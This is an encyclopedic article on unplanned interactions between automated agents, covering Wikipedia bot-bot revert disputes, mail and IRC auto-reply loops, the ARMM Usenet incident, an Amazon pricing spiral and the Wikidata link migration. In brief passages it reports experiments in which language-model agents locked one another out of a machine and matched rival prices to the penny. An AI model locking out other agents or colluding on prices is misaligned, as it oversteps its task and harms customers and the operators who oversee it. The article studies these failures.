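# Unintended interactions between automated agents on online platforms

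## How automated agents come to interfere with one another

Unintended interactions between automated agents occur when programs belonging to different people act on the same website or network and produce effects that none of those people planned. Two programs may undo each other's edits to an encyclopedia article for months. Two automatic email responders may reply to each other until a mailbox is full. Pricing programs for rival shops may keep prices high even though the shopkeepers have never spoken. Often every program involved works exactly as its author intended, so the problem cannot be traced to a faulty one.

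### Bots, agents, platforms and reverts

A platform is a website or network on which many users, human or automated, change or add to shared content. Examples include Wikipedia, sites where programmers keep shared code, and marketplaces where sellers post prices. A bot is a program that acts on a platform through an account or interface without a person approving each action. Wikipedia's bot policy similarly distinguishes bots, which need no further human decisions after launch, from "assisted" editing tools, which leave the decision on each edit to the user. Under the policy, operators should also run each bot from a separate account, usually one whose name ends in "Bot". Largely because of this, so much research on the subject concerns Wikipedia, where anyone can read the full history of a page and see which edits came from programs. Bots made about 15% of all edits across Wikipedia's language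 editions in 2014, according to earlier work cited in *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016).

Most of those bots follow fixed rules. A language-model agent ("agent" for short) is a bot whose actions come from a large language model using tools. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on its task, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome, and starts again. Software around the model turns its output into actions and passes the results back to it. Reid and colleagues point out that chess engines and rule-based automation also have such a loop. Agents differ from these earlier systems in their generality. The same agent can edit a page, answer a message and book a table, even in situations its operator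 did not foresee.

A revert is an edit that undoes an earlier edit. Wikipedia's help page on reverting counts any edit that returns all or part of a page to a previous version. Researchers mostly use a narrower definition, the identity revert, which restores the whole page exactly to an earlier version, because a computer can find these reverts without understanding the text. The program computes a short fingerprint of the page after every edit and looks for fingerprints that recur. This method misses partial reverts, which remove only part of an edit. In a bot-bot revert, bots made both the original edit and the one that undid it, but this does not necessarily indicate a conflict. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, observe that a community can change its mind, so a bot may rightly undo an edit that followed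 policy a year earlier. Repeated back-and-forth reverts on one page are much better evidence of a conflict than any single revert.

People who build bots seldom intend them to interact. But a platform holds only one current version of each article, so a bot written to tidy dates works on the same text as any other bot editing that article. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gives a codebase, a calendar and a budget as typical places where one person's agent now encounters another's. The agents can affect each other without exchanging messages, because the changes one makes become part of what the next one finds.

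Conflicts between agents are easier to stop when someone has authority over all of them. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company whose own two programs collide can switch one off. A wiki with a bot policy roughly fits the second case, and its administrators can block an account. On the open internet, the operator of one program may have no way to find out who runs the other.

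### Two rules on one page

A small model shows how two sound programs can produce an endless dispute. Let *s* stand for the state of a page, meaning its complete text. Bot A applies a rule *f*, which turns the page *s* into *f*(*s*). Bot B applies a rule *g*. If *f*(*s*) = *s*, bot A has nothing to change and makes no edit. Starting from some page *s* and taking turns, the two bots produce the sequence

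*s*, *f*(*s*), *g*(*f*(*s*)), *f*(*g*(*f*(*s*))), …

If the sequence reaches a state that both rules leave unchanged, so that *f*(*s*) = *s* and *g*(*s*) = *s*, editing stops until somebody else changes the page. If the bots cannot reach such a state, editing continues for as long as the programs run. If the two rules can produce only a limited number of versions, the sequence must eventually return to an earlier version and repeat from there. In the simplest case, the page alternates between two versions.

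Suppose bot A rewrites every date in the form "5 March 2024", and bot B rewrites every date in the form "March 5, 2024". Either bot, alone on a page, makes one edit and then has nothing left to change. In symbols, *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*), where *s* is the page and *f* applies the bot's rule. But no page with a full date on it satisfies both rules. A page without dates would, but neither bot deletes dates, so together they never reach a version that both leave unchanged.

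Suppose bot A checks the page once a day and bot B checks it once every 30 days. Each time B runs, it changes the dates, and A changes them back within a day. A then has nothing to change until B runs again, so the two bots make two edits every 30 days, or about 24 a year. Readers nearly always see A's format, and the edits look like routine upkeep to anyone glancing through the page's history.

Suppose instead that the bots follow the same rules, but each watches the page and reacts 10 seconds after the other's edit. The page then receives 8,640 edits a day, about 130,000 times as many as before.

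| When the bots act | Edits to the page |
| --- | --- |
| A daily, B every 30 days | about 24 a year |
| A hourly, B every 30 days | about 24 a year |
| A daily, B every 7 days | about 104 a year |
| A and B both daily, at different hours | 730 a year |
| Each 10 seconds after the other | 8,640 a day |

When bots run on fixed timetables, the slower one determines how often they revert each other, which is why running A every hour makes no difference. Bots with the same timers will edit at the same rate whether their rules conflict over a comma or over whether a paragraph should exist. Geiger and Halfaker borrow a distinction from research on teams between task conflict, which is disagreement over what should be done, and process conflict, which is disagreement over how to do something both sides want done. The two operators in the example both want uniform dates, so theirs is a process conflict.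 It is trivial, but it can still generate thousands of edits a day. The number of reverts is therefore a poor guide to how serious a dispute is.

Timing on Wikipedia fits this account. Tsvetkova and colleagues measured the gaps between successive reverts within pairs of editors and found that the typical gap between bots was about one month. Between people, gaps clustered around two minutes, 24 hours and one year. Their explanation is that people use tools that report live changes to a short list of articles, while bots work systematically through large numbers of pages and have to space out their edits, at the time usually by 10 seconds. This is an inference, but a plausible one, because a bot that edits 250,000 pages at one edit every 10 seconds takes 29 days to return to the first page.

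A speed limit of this kind does little to stop a loop on a single page. The norm in Wikipedia's bot policy is now a maximum of twenty edits a minute without explicit approval, and each bot in the 10-second example makes only three. The limit protects the servers and gives people time to review a bot's work, but to catch the date bots, somebody would have to count edits per page or notice the same two accounts alternating.

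Research that relies on identity reverts can also miss the slow version of the loop. If a person corrects a spelling mistake between B's edit and A's next one, A still restores the old date format, but the page now differs from every earlier version, so its fingerprint matches none of them. This will happen often on a busy article with a month between rounds, but rarely in the fast loop, because there is so little time between edits.

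Language-model agents fit the model less well, because *f* is no longer a fixed rule. An agent can read the history of a page, work out that another program is undoing its changes, and then stop, ask its operator what to do, or look for ways to shut the other program out. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents with contradictory instructions sometimes agreed to a truce and sometimes locked one another out of the machine. Whether a loop between agents lasts therefore depends heavily on how they respond when they find their work undone, and not only on their instructions.

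### Four outcomes

The date bots are an example of agents undoing each other's work. A conflict loop is a series of actions in which automated agents keep undoing or blocking each other's work. It wastes effort, fills the page history, and can leave an article in the version produced by whichever bot edits more often, even though no one chose that version on its merits.

Endless replies have a similar cause but look different. Each program adds something whenever the last message came from someone else. Nothing is deleted, so there are no reverts to count, and the page or mailbox keeps growing. This is a message loop, a series of automatic replies in which each triggers the next. The programs need not disagree and may, for example, be thanking each other. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) reviews a close parallel in home automation under several names, including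 "action loop". The result of one rule triggers another, either directly or through a chain of rules. In the same way, three mail programs can keep a loop going even if no two of them answer each other directly.

Crowding happens when many agents use the same limited resource, even if they never disagree or reply to one another. One agent that asks a server every second whether its job is ready puts almost no load on it, but ten thousand such agents send 864 million requests a day. Human attention can also run short. If a volunteer needs ten minutes to check one machine-written article, 200 new articles a day require about 33 hours of checking. Copies of the same language model make crowding worse because, as Anthropic found, they tend to act alike in the same situation, so they may all pick the same moment or the same queue. If the shared choice is a mistake, the result is a correlated failure,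 in which many agents go wrong at once because they share a model, instructions or information.

Unplanned cooperation differs from the other kinds of interference because it may look like success to the programs' operators. Suppose two shops use bots that match each other's price within a minute. Both shops buy the goods for 10 and happen to start selling them at 30. If one cuts its price to 25, it gains customers for a minute, but then its rival also charges 25 and both earn less than before. Neither has a reason to cut, so the price stays at 30. In terms of the two-rule model, the bots have settled into a state that neither changes, at the customers' expense. Real agents can do this without exchanging messages. In one of Anthropic's pricing experiments, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public price list. Unplanned cooperation can also involve sharing information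 or dividing up work, and whether that is harmful depends on whether the people in charge needed the agents to work separately.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts failures by the agents' goals into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate in a setting where they should not, such as a market. This scheme is useful for deciding which incentives to change, but it is harder to apply to a platform's record, which shows edits but not goals. The date bots, for example, have the same goal if it is described as "uniform dates" but different goals if the formats are named. The four outcomes above describe what happens to the shared content, which an outsider can check.

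### Why testing each agent alone misses them

Bot A's author will probably test it before launch by putting some badly formatted dates on a practice page. The bot corrects them and, as it should, changes nothing on a second run. Bot B passes the same test. The flaw lies in the combination of *f* and *g*, and neither author has both. Testing one agent alone misses the other outcomes too. An automatic reply looks fine when the tester sends one message and doesn't answer the reply. Crowding and price understandings cannot occur with only one agent.

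Software engineers called this problem feature interaction long before language models existed. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) repeats the standard example, which comes from telephones. One team builds call forwarding, another builds call waiting, and both features work until a call comes in on a busy line, which each handles differently. Although any particular conflict can be blamed on an incomplete specification, a complete one would have to cover features that nobody has thought of yet. On an open platform, it would have to cover bots that may arrive years later.

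Writers on language-model agents have come to the same view. Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Hammond and colleagues criticized developers in 2025 for testing AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. In August 2026, Anderson found in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that the safety documents accompanying new models still contained very few tests with more than one agent. Paliskara and colleagues provided experimental support using tasks in which current models could handle each request on its own. Teams with one agent per user still did worse overall than one agent serving all the users.

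A tester can catch some of these conflicts easily. If bot A's author undoes one of its edits by hand and the bot makes the edit again, the risk of a loop is clear. This test works because the author acts as the opposing bot. Testing every real combination is much harder. The network of bot-bot reverts that Tsvetkova and colleagues drew for English Wikipedia had 319 members, which makes 50,721 possible pairs, even without counting groups of three. A supervised trial on the live site helps only if the other program runs during it. Because bot B runs every 30 days, a one-week trial of bot A has roughly one chance in four of including a day on which B runs. Even then, the log would show bot A correcting dates as intended, so the conflict could go unnoticed.

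## Loops between simple programs in mail, chat, newsgroups and online shops, 1980s to 2011

Automatic replies have long caused loops on computer networks, and engineers had worked out several remedies by the mid-1990s. The simplest case involves two people on holiday. The Unix program *vacation*, in use since the 1980s, answers a person's mail with a note that they are away. Suppose Alice writes to Bob and then switches on her vacation program. Bob is away too, so his program answers her message. Alice's program replies to that answer, and Bob's program replies to the reply. If each reply takes five seconds, the programs exchange 17,280 messages a day until a mailbox fills up or one of them comes back.

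### Mail

Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, uses a pair of automatic responders like these to explain how a mail loop starts. The document, RFC 3834 in the series that defines how the internet's protocols work, also warns of "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which each message triggers several others. Suppose ten members of a mailing list are away and their programs reply to the list, which forwards everything to every member. One post brings ten replies. Each reply reaches the nine other programs, so they send 90 more messages, then 810 in the next round.

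Moore's main remedy is to label machine-sent mail with a header line called Auto-Submitted. Automatic replies should carry the value "auto-replied", and other machine-sent mail, such as a nightly report, should carry "auto-generated". A responder should not answer mail with either value.

The label works only if one program writes it and the other checks for it. Suppose Alice's program does both, but Bob's is older and does neither. Bob's program answers Alice's reply despite the label. That answer has no label, so Alice's program treats it as a message from a person and replies. The loop continues even though Alice's program follows the rule. Moore recommends several other precautions, some of which work without Bob's cooperation.

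| Precaution in Alice's program | Does it stop the loop if Bob's program takes no precautions? |
| --- | --- |
| Label replies, and ignore labelled mail | No |
| Send the same sender at most one notice in seven days | Yes, unless Bob's program keeps changing its address |
| Send replies with an empty return address | Yes, if Bob's program replies to the return address; no, if it uses the "From" line |
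| Answer only mail that names Alice as a recipient | No, because Bob's replies name her; this rule is for mailing lists |

The seven-day limit is the most dependable of these because Alice's program needs only a record of its own replies. The limit has little downside, since Bob would learn nothing new from a second notice within the week.

Most of this is advice, though Moore does forbid responders to answer every message blindly or to send a reply to an empty address. Nobody inspects vacation programs before people install them, so the pressure to comply was mostly social. The week the document came out, Stuart (2004), in *RFC3834*, told a mailing list of network operators that they could now cite a standard when reminding subscribers whose programs answered list mail.

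Mail servers also count hops to stop forwarding loops. Suppose Alice forwards her work mail to her home address and her home mail to her work address. A single message then circles between the two servers. Each server adds a "Received" line to the message's header, and a server can reject a message that has too many of these lines. The mail standard suggests a threshold of at least 100. Similarly, each article on Usenet, a network of discussion groups, carries a list of the machines it has passed through, so that servers can avoid sending it in circles. Hop counting does not catch the loop between Alice and Bob, because every reply is a new message with a new count.

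Jacob Palme had proposed a counter that would carry over from one reply to the next. His draft of the Auto-Submitted header included a value for exchanges between programs, "inter-application", followed by a number. In an early version, the number counted down and the sender was responsible for stopping the loop. He then changed it to count up and made the recipient responsible. The later version seems better, because the person whose mailbox is filling can set the limit. Moore based his definition of the header on Palme's draft but simplified it, and the standard has no counter. According to Moore, Palme's draft had met no significant objections and stalled over minor ones.

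### Chat

Internet Relay Chat (IRC) delivers typed messages at once to everyone in a channel, so two programs that answer each other can make the channel unreadable within seconds. *Internet Relay Chat Protocol* (Oikarinen and Reed, 1993), also known as RFC 1459, includes a rule to prevent this. IRC has two commands for sending text, PRIVMSG and NOTICE, which work in much the same way, except that programs must never reply automatically to a NOTICE. Even servers may not return an error message in response to one. Oikarinen and Reed explain that the rule is meant to avoid loops between programs that reply automatically.

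Suppose two bots in a channel both answer "hello" with "hello". If they reply with PRIVMSG, one greeting from a visitor starts an endless exchange, but if they use NOTICE, the visitor gets two greetings and the bots stop.

The rule has the same weakness as the mail label. A bot that replies to notices with ordinary messages can still draw a bot that follows the rule into a loop. IRC had the advantage of setting its rule in 1993, when the network was only a few years old. Mail got its standard label after people had been using vacation programs for about two decades, so much existing software ignored it.

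### ARMM

Usenet's best-known loop, also in 1993, involved only one program. Usenet's servers pass postings on to one another, and a special posting called a cancel message is a request for servers to delete an earlier posting. Users generally considered it very rude to cancel other people's postings.

Richard Depew, a Usenet user in Ohio, objected to a server that let people post anonymously to any newsgroup, whether or not its readers wanted anonymous postings. In March 1993 he wrote to people who had used the server to post in the science newsgroups. The letter, Depew (1993), *Re: warning to "sci" anonymous posters*, announced a script called Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation, or ARMM, which would cancel all postings from that server to those groups. He planned to run it for less than 48 hours to show that this kind of enforcement could work. He promised to switch it off if the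 server's operator accepted a compromise, and to respect the wishes of any newsgroup that voted for anonymous postings, but the letter included no plan for a malfunction.

At the end of the month ARMM went wrong. According to the *ARMM* entry in the Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, the part of the program meant to recognise anonymous postings also recognised ARMM's own control messages, so each message it sent triggered another. The messages went to news.admin.policy, the newsgroup where people discussed how to run Usenet. Skirvin (1999), in *Cancel Messages*, a guide for Usenet users, blames "a simple spelling error" by Depew and says the incident lasted several hours. The two explanations are compatible if the misspelling broke the test that should have excluded ARMM's own messages, but that connection is not in either source.

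The sources agree that there were about 200 messages, but their dates differ by a day. Templeton's *Origin of the term "spam" to mean net abuse* gives 31 March 1993, as does a post by the Usenet user Joel Furr, quoted in Digital Trends' *Why junk email is spam*. One copy of the Jargon File gives 30 March and another gives 31 March. The Jargon File entry repeats Furr's wording almost exactly, so it is probably not an independent source, and 31 March is the better-supported date.

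Two hundred messages over several hours is an average of about one a minute or less, but each message added text to the subject, identification code and other header lines of the one before. If each added 50 characters, the 200th message would carry 10,000 extra characters, about five full screens of the period, and the whole series would carry about a million. Twice as many messages would carry roughly four times as much added text. According to the Jargon File, the headers did reach several screens each, and the messages crashed at least one mail system. They also annoyed people who paid line charges to receive Usenet.

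Unlike the date bots described earlier, ARMM had a fault that its author could have found by testing it alone. Skirvin advises anyone writing such a program to try it first in a newsgroup that exists only on their own machine, and to build in safeguards. He thinks a worse accident occurred when a misconfigured program cancelled everything posted from netcom.com, an internet provider. He also asks operators to announce their cancellations publicly and give a reliable contact address, so that people can complain when a program removes the wrong posts.

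ARMM discredited automatic cancellation only briefly. Depew apologised, and according to Templeton, later programs that used the same idea but were better engineered brought newsgroup spam under control. Usenet also saw something close to a conflict loop. A program called NewsAgent deleted other people's postings by sending out random text marked as replacing them. By Skirvin's account, these messages were themselves cancelled almost immediately and the originals went back up. This alternation of deleting and restoring closely resembles a revert dispute on a wiki, although NewsAgent's users were attacking Usenet on purpose.

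### *The Making of a Fly*

In April 2011 two booksellers' programs pushed the price of a biology textbook on Amazon above $23 million. Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the case in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011). A member of his laboratory wanted another copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, published in 1992 and out of print. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The other new copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

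Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out the pattern. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. If *b* is bordeebook's price at the start of a round, profnath moves to 0.9983*b*, and bordeebook then moves to

1.270589 × 0.9983 × *b* ≈ 1.268429*b*.

Each round therefore raised the price by nearly 27%, doubling it about every three rounds. After *n* rounds the price was *b* × 1.268429ⁿ.

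The formula fits the recorded prices closely. Ten rounds of repricing from $2,198,177.95 give a figure within $50 of the peak, $23,698,655.93. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), citing CNN, reports that Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, and those ten days also fit ten rounds at one a day.

Nobody recorded how the climb began, but the same formula gives a rough idea of how long it took. If it had started at $100, bordeebook's price would have risen as follows.

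| Rounds | Price |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | $100 |
| 10 | $1,078 |
| 20 | about $11,600 |
| 30 | about $125,000 |
| 40 | about $1.35 million |
| 50 | about $14.6 million |
| 52 | about $23.4 million |

The number of rounds is the logarithm of the total increase divided by the logarithm of the increase per round: ln(236,987) / ln(1.268429) ≈ 52.05. At one round a day, the spiral would have begun in late February, about seven weeks before the peak. This is an extrapolation, since Eisen saw only the last ten rounds and the sellers may have started from a different price or changed their rules. A different starting price would have little effect on the result, since starting from $200 instead of $100 removes only three rounds.

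Each rule made sense by itself. Eisen supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut the other sellers. His preferred explanation for bordeebook's higher price was that it had no copy. It had far more customer ratings than most sellers and could hope that some buyers would pay extra for a trusted name. If someone ordered the book, bordeebook would have to buy it from another seller, so it had to charge well above the other seller's price. Both explanations are guesses, but they account for the two multipliers.

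Against a person who charged a fixed $100, profnath's program would have settled at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06. The two programs were unstable only in combination, and in the two-rule model the only price that satisfies both rules is zero. The date bots alternated between two versions of a page, whereas the booksellers' prices could rise without limit. Because profnath undercut by so little, a markup smaller than 27% would also have sent prices upwards, though more slowly, as long as it was above about 0.17%.

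If both sellers had undercut each other by profnath's margin, the price would have fallen instead, halving in about 200 rounds. Sellers have an obvious reason to set a minimum price, because selling below cost loses money. The need for a maximum is easier to overlook, because an absurdly high price only means that nobody buys. Both sellers also seem to have had large catalogues. They had collected over 8,000 and over 125,000 ratings in the previous year, so they were unlikely to notice one unsold textbook. Eisen blamed the lack of any "built-in sanity check on the prices".

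The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. Accounts differ on who stepped in. Eisen wrote in his post only that somebody had noticed, but UPI (2011) reported that he thought an Amazon worker had probably corrected the prices by hand. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath. Bordeebook's new price was 1.270589 times profnath's, to the cent, so its program was probably still following its old rule and only profnath's price needed to be changed. If profnath's old rule had also resumed, the price would have passed its previous peak after 51 more rounds.

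### A mark, a counter or a limit

The remedies for these loops are a mark that identifies a message as automatic, a counter that eventually stops the exchange, or a limit on a value such as a price. They differ mainly in how much cooperation they need. A mark works only if other people's programs are written to check for it, which is realistic when the rule is part of a protocol from the start, as it was in IRC, but much harder once thousands of older programs are in use. A mark would not have helped the booksellers because, if Eisen's explanation is right, bordeebook had to follow profnath's price whether a person or a program had set it.

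A counter can stop a loop even if only one of the programs has it, as the seven-day limit on vacation notices does, but someone has to decide how many rounds are normal. Two notices in a week are too many, while a price may reasonably change every day for a year. A bookseller's program would therefore have to count something more specific, such as ten price rises in a row without a sale.

A price ceiling would have been the easiest fix for the booksellers. A $500 ceiling in just one of the two programs would have stopped a climb from $100 within eight rounds. Such a ceiling catches only absurd prices, so it would not detect collusion among language-model agents that keep prices high but believable.

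All these devices can stop a loop without anyone working out whether or how the programs' rules conflict. That is enough for vacation notices, because nobody needs the repeats, but not for two bots that keep rewriting dates on the same page in different formats. A counter could halt the bots after three rounds, but the page would keep whichever format came last, and a person would still have to decide which one it should have.

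## Wikipedia's bots and the rules made for them, 2002 to 2013

Wikipedia's community is supposed to settle questions such as which date format to use before any bot acts on them. On the English edition, a committee of volunteers called the Bot Approvals Group checks that this has happened. The group has existed in some form since 2004, but bots came first. *Bots vs. Wikipedians, Anons vs. Logged-Ins* (Steiner, 2014) dates the first large-scale bot to October 2002, when Derek Ramsey began adding articles about American towns, all built from one text template.

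### What the bots did

For the first few years, researchers could mostly ignore bots. Geiger's chapter in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Critical Point of View* (2011) cites studies from 2005 and 2006 that put bots' share of Wikipedia edits at 2 to 4% at most. Geiger's own figures, from about 2009, were much higher. In *Open Algorithmic Systems*, Geiger and Halfaker (2016) found that bots made more than a quarter of one month's edits on the English edition.

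| Edition and date | Bots' share of edits |
| --- | --- |
| English, 2005–2006 | 2–4% at most |
| English, about 2009 | about 16% |
| Japanese, about 2009 | about 10% |
| French, about 2009 | about 30% |
| All editions, 2014 | about 15% |
| English, January 2016 | 28% (20% in articles) |

These figures cover periods of different lengths, so small differences between them mean little. Earlier research cited by Tsvetkova and colleagues found that bots made more than half of all edits, and sometimes all of them, in small and endangered languages. Few accounts did the bot editing. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) counts 2,164 bots, past and present, in the English edition's own list.

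Removing vandalism was the bots' most visible job. In 2006, when vandals were inserting references to the cartoon character Squidward across the encyclopedia, an administrator called Tawker wrote a bot that recognised the text and undid the edits. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) describes a more capable successor, ClueBot NG, which uses machine learning. By mid-2012 it was rejecting more than 40,000 edits a month, with a median delay of 5 seconds.

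Other bots maintained the templates that display notices at the top of articles. When an administrator locked a page against editing, one bot added a notice about the lock, and another removed the notice when the lock ended. Similar bots handled notices for articles that had no category or that no other page linked to.

Repairing double redirects and maintaining interwiki links accounted for 95.8% of the article edits in which one bot reverted another, according to Geiger and Halfaker's 2017 paper on seven language editions of Wikipedia.

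### Repairing double redirects

Each article has one official title. Pages called redirects forward readers to the article from alternative spellings and older names. Renaming an article leaves a redirect at the old title, so a second renaming can create a double redirect, which points to another redirect instead of to the article. To repair it, a bot looks for the chain A → B → C and changes page A to point straight to C.

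The table follows an article that starts at title A and moves to B, then to C, then back to B.

| Event | Page A | Page B | Page C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An editor renames A to B | forwards to B | article | none |
| An editor renames B to C | forwards to B | forwards to C | article |
| The first bot repairs A | forwards to C | forwards to C | article |
| An editor renames C to B | forwards to C | article | forwards to B |
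| The second bot repairs A | forwards to B | article | forwards to B |

Page A ends with exactly the text it had at the start, so a fingerprint search counts the second bot's edit as a revert of the first bot's. But both bots followed the same rule, and only the people choosing the titles made substantive changes.

Geiger and Halfaker trace one example, the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In July 2008 an editor replaced the hyphen in its title with a longer dash. In February 2009 another editor put spaces around the dash, and less than five hours later a bot called Xqbot repaired the old hyphenated page, which forwarded to the article. A third editor removed the spaces in September, and DarknessBot pointed the hyphenated page back to where it had pointed before Xqbot's edit. Many other pages forwarded to the same article, so removing the spaces led to 24 more bot-bot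 reverts within a few minutes.

Xqbot and DarknessBot had different operators but used the same code to repair redirects. The code comes with pywikibot, a free toolkit for writing Wikipedia bots, and operators can easily add it to a bot that does some other job. Having several bots do this job does no harm, because a bot that arrives second finds page A already pointing to C and makes no edit. Repairs also continue when one volunteer switches off their bot.

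The approval process also did little to prevent duplication. One request on Wikipedia was for a bot, written with an earlier version of the toolkit, that would add, change and fix interwiki links. A reviewer approved it quickly because of its good record there and on the German edition. The bot policy still lets reviewers approve duplicates of existing tasks without a trial.

### Links between languages

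Interwiki links connect an article to those on the same subject in other languages. Before 2013, every article carried its own list of these links, hidden in its text. If a subject had articles in *n* languages, each article listed the other *n* − 1, so the editions together stored *n*(*n* − 1) links, or 2,450 for 50 languages.

When editors renamed the English article, bots had to replace the old title in the lists on the other 49 articles. If the editors then restored the old title, bots had to make another 49 edits. Where a different bot made the second edit and nobody had changed the page in between, the page returned exactly to an earlier version. Two renamings by people on one wiki could therefore produce up to 49 bot-bot reverts on the others. A new article in a 51st language required 50 edits to existing pages and a full list on the new one.

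This probably explains why bots dominated the small editions. The number of link edits in an edition depended on how often editors in other editions created and renamed articles, so an edition with five active writers could receive far more link edits than human edits.

### Approval and other controls

Under the English Wikipedia's bot policy, anyone who wants to run a bot must first file a public request. The request must state precisely what the bot will do and link to discussions showing that the community wants it done. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, which includes people who do not write bots, typically authorises a short trial. The operator checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes, and the group then approves or declines the task. A completely new task usually needs a new request. The policy quotes an editor who compares approval to a driving licence, in that it does not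 entitle the holder to cause harm.

Public requests let reviewers catch some of the clashes that testing one bot alone cannot reveal. Geiger and Halfaker reported in 2016, for example, that Wikipedians had rejected fully automatic spelling bots because such a bot needs a dictionary, and the community had never agreed to use only one national variety of English. Two spelling bots with different dictionaries would have behaved like the date bots. Rejecting all such bots avoids the dispute but leaves people to make the corrections.

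Each bot has a separate account, so its edits can be traced to it. The account's page must name the operator, who has to answer complaints and repair damage. Each edit also needs an informative summary. A "bot" flag on the account keeps its edits from filling the default list of recent changes by hiding them, but this also means fewer people see a mistake. A new bot gets the flag only after approval, so its trial edits stay visible, and some approval groups deliberately leave the flag off even after approval.

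Wikipedia's bot policy earlier set a gap of 10 seconds between edits. For removing vandalism, which is more urgent, Tsvetkova and colleagues give the gap as 5 seconds. By May 2024 the policy had shortened the gap to 3 seconds, though bots should still do less urgent work, such as renaming categories, more slowly.

Wikipedia also has a rule that can stop a loop. The three-revert rule forbids any user, including a bot, to reverse other users' edits to an article more than three times in 24 hours. Geiger's chapter in the Institute of Network Cultures collection describes a program, 3RRBot, that reported violations to administrators. Date bots that responded to each other after 10 seconds would break the rule in under two minutes, but if they responded after a month, as is typical of bots, they would never break it.

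Opt-outs go back to a dispute that began in December 2006. Wikipedians are supposed to sign their comments on discussion pages, and HagermanBot added a signature when someone forgot. Tawker, by then a member of the approvals group, asked its operator a few questions and approved it about 24 hours later. Nobody else took part. People had long added missing signatures for one another, but only sometimes, and often days or weeks late. The bot did it immediately every time, and a growing number of editors objected. They eventually got a way to opt out. Geiger quotes one administrator's view that "bots ought to be better behaved than people".

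An editor can now tag a page as off limits to bots, but the policy only recommends that bots check for the tag. The tag has the same weakness as the label on automatic mail, since a bot that does not check for it will edit the page anyway. Any administrator can also block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approval, and a block works even if the bot is not programmed to check for it. The English edition had about 1,250 administrators in 2017. Many bots also have a stop button on their user page, which the policy recommends trying before a block.

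Dozens of other language editions have similar procedures. The English policy also covers people who edit in a "bot-like" way, at high speed or on a large scale. In March 2026, Wikipedians disagreed about whether that provision was enough to cover language-model agents. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* explains that an agent can edit at a person's pace and volume, so a rule aimed at fast editing may not cover it.

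### Addbot and the move to Wikidata

By early 2013, interwiki links could be kept in Wikidata, a database shared by all the Wikipedias. It has one entry for each subject, which lists the articles on that subject in every language. *Wikidata* (2018), a paper on how people and bots work together there, recounts that the site's first bots collected the existing links from all the Wikipedias and imported them. For a subject with articles in 50 languages, 2,450 links became 50 lines in one entry. Renaming one of those articles now required one change to the entry instead of edits to the 49 other articles.

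The old lists of links were still in the articles, and removing them could set bots against each other. A link bot that its operator had not adapted to Wikidata would find the links missing and put them back. Another bot would then delete them again, and the two would keep undoing each other's edits. In February 2013 a commenter in The Signpost (2013), Wikipedia's community newspaper, wrote that editions already connected to Wikidata were holding off on removing the lists for fear of this.

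Some editors also doubted that the links were worth removing. Wikipedia's *Wikidata interwiki RFC*, a proposal from early 2013, opposed edits that only removed links, because readers would see no difference and the database would gain more than four million edits. To prevent a loop, the proposal barred link bots from restoring removed links. Volunteers would try to contact the bots' operators before the change, and administrators could block any bot that still had not been updated.

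On 14 February 2013 Adam Shoreland, an employee of Wikimedia Deutschland in Berlin, asked the Bot Approvals Group to let his bot, Addbot, remove the links. This was the 32nd task he had proposed for the account. Addbot would look up each English article on Wikidata and delete from the article any links recorded there. Several members of the group discussed the plan and approved a full run within two days, despite the earlier proposal against edits of this kind.

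The task affected link bots on many wikis, and permission from the English edition did not cover the others. Shoreland therefore also obtained approval from other language editions and from Wikidata, as well as a global approval for wikis too small to have their own procedure. He set up a central public page listing which communities had agreed and when the bot would run on each wiki.

Between 5 and 25 March 2013, Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots on the English Wikipedia, about one every 12 seconds. Geiger and Halfaker report that it finished the work as planned, with no major objections. They present the case as a model of coordination, although judged only by the number of reverts, it would look like the worst conflict between bots on record.

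The figure probably understates how many pages Addbot cleaned, because a search for identity reverts misses most articles that people had improved since a bot added the links. Geiger and Halfaker count only 99,694 bot-bot reverts in English articles in all of 2013. Unless the two counts use different methods, at least 46,920 of Addbot's reverts must have been on other kinds of page, such as categories.

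In April another operator proposed a bot to remove links that Addbot had missed. A reviewer in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/Hazard-Bot 18* (2013) pointed out that Addbot and a second bot were already doing this. The reviewer asked how the new bot would handle edit conflicts, which arise when two users try to save the same page at once, but expected no trouble if it only removed links. That seems right, since bots that only delete links cannot undo each other's edits.

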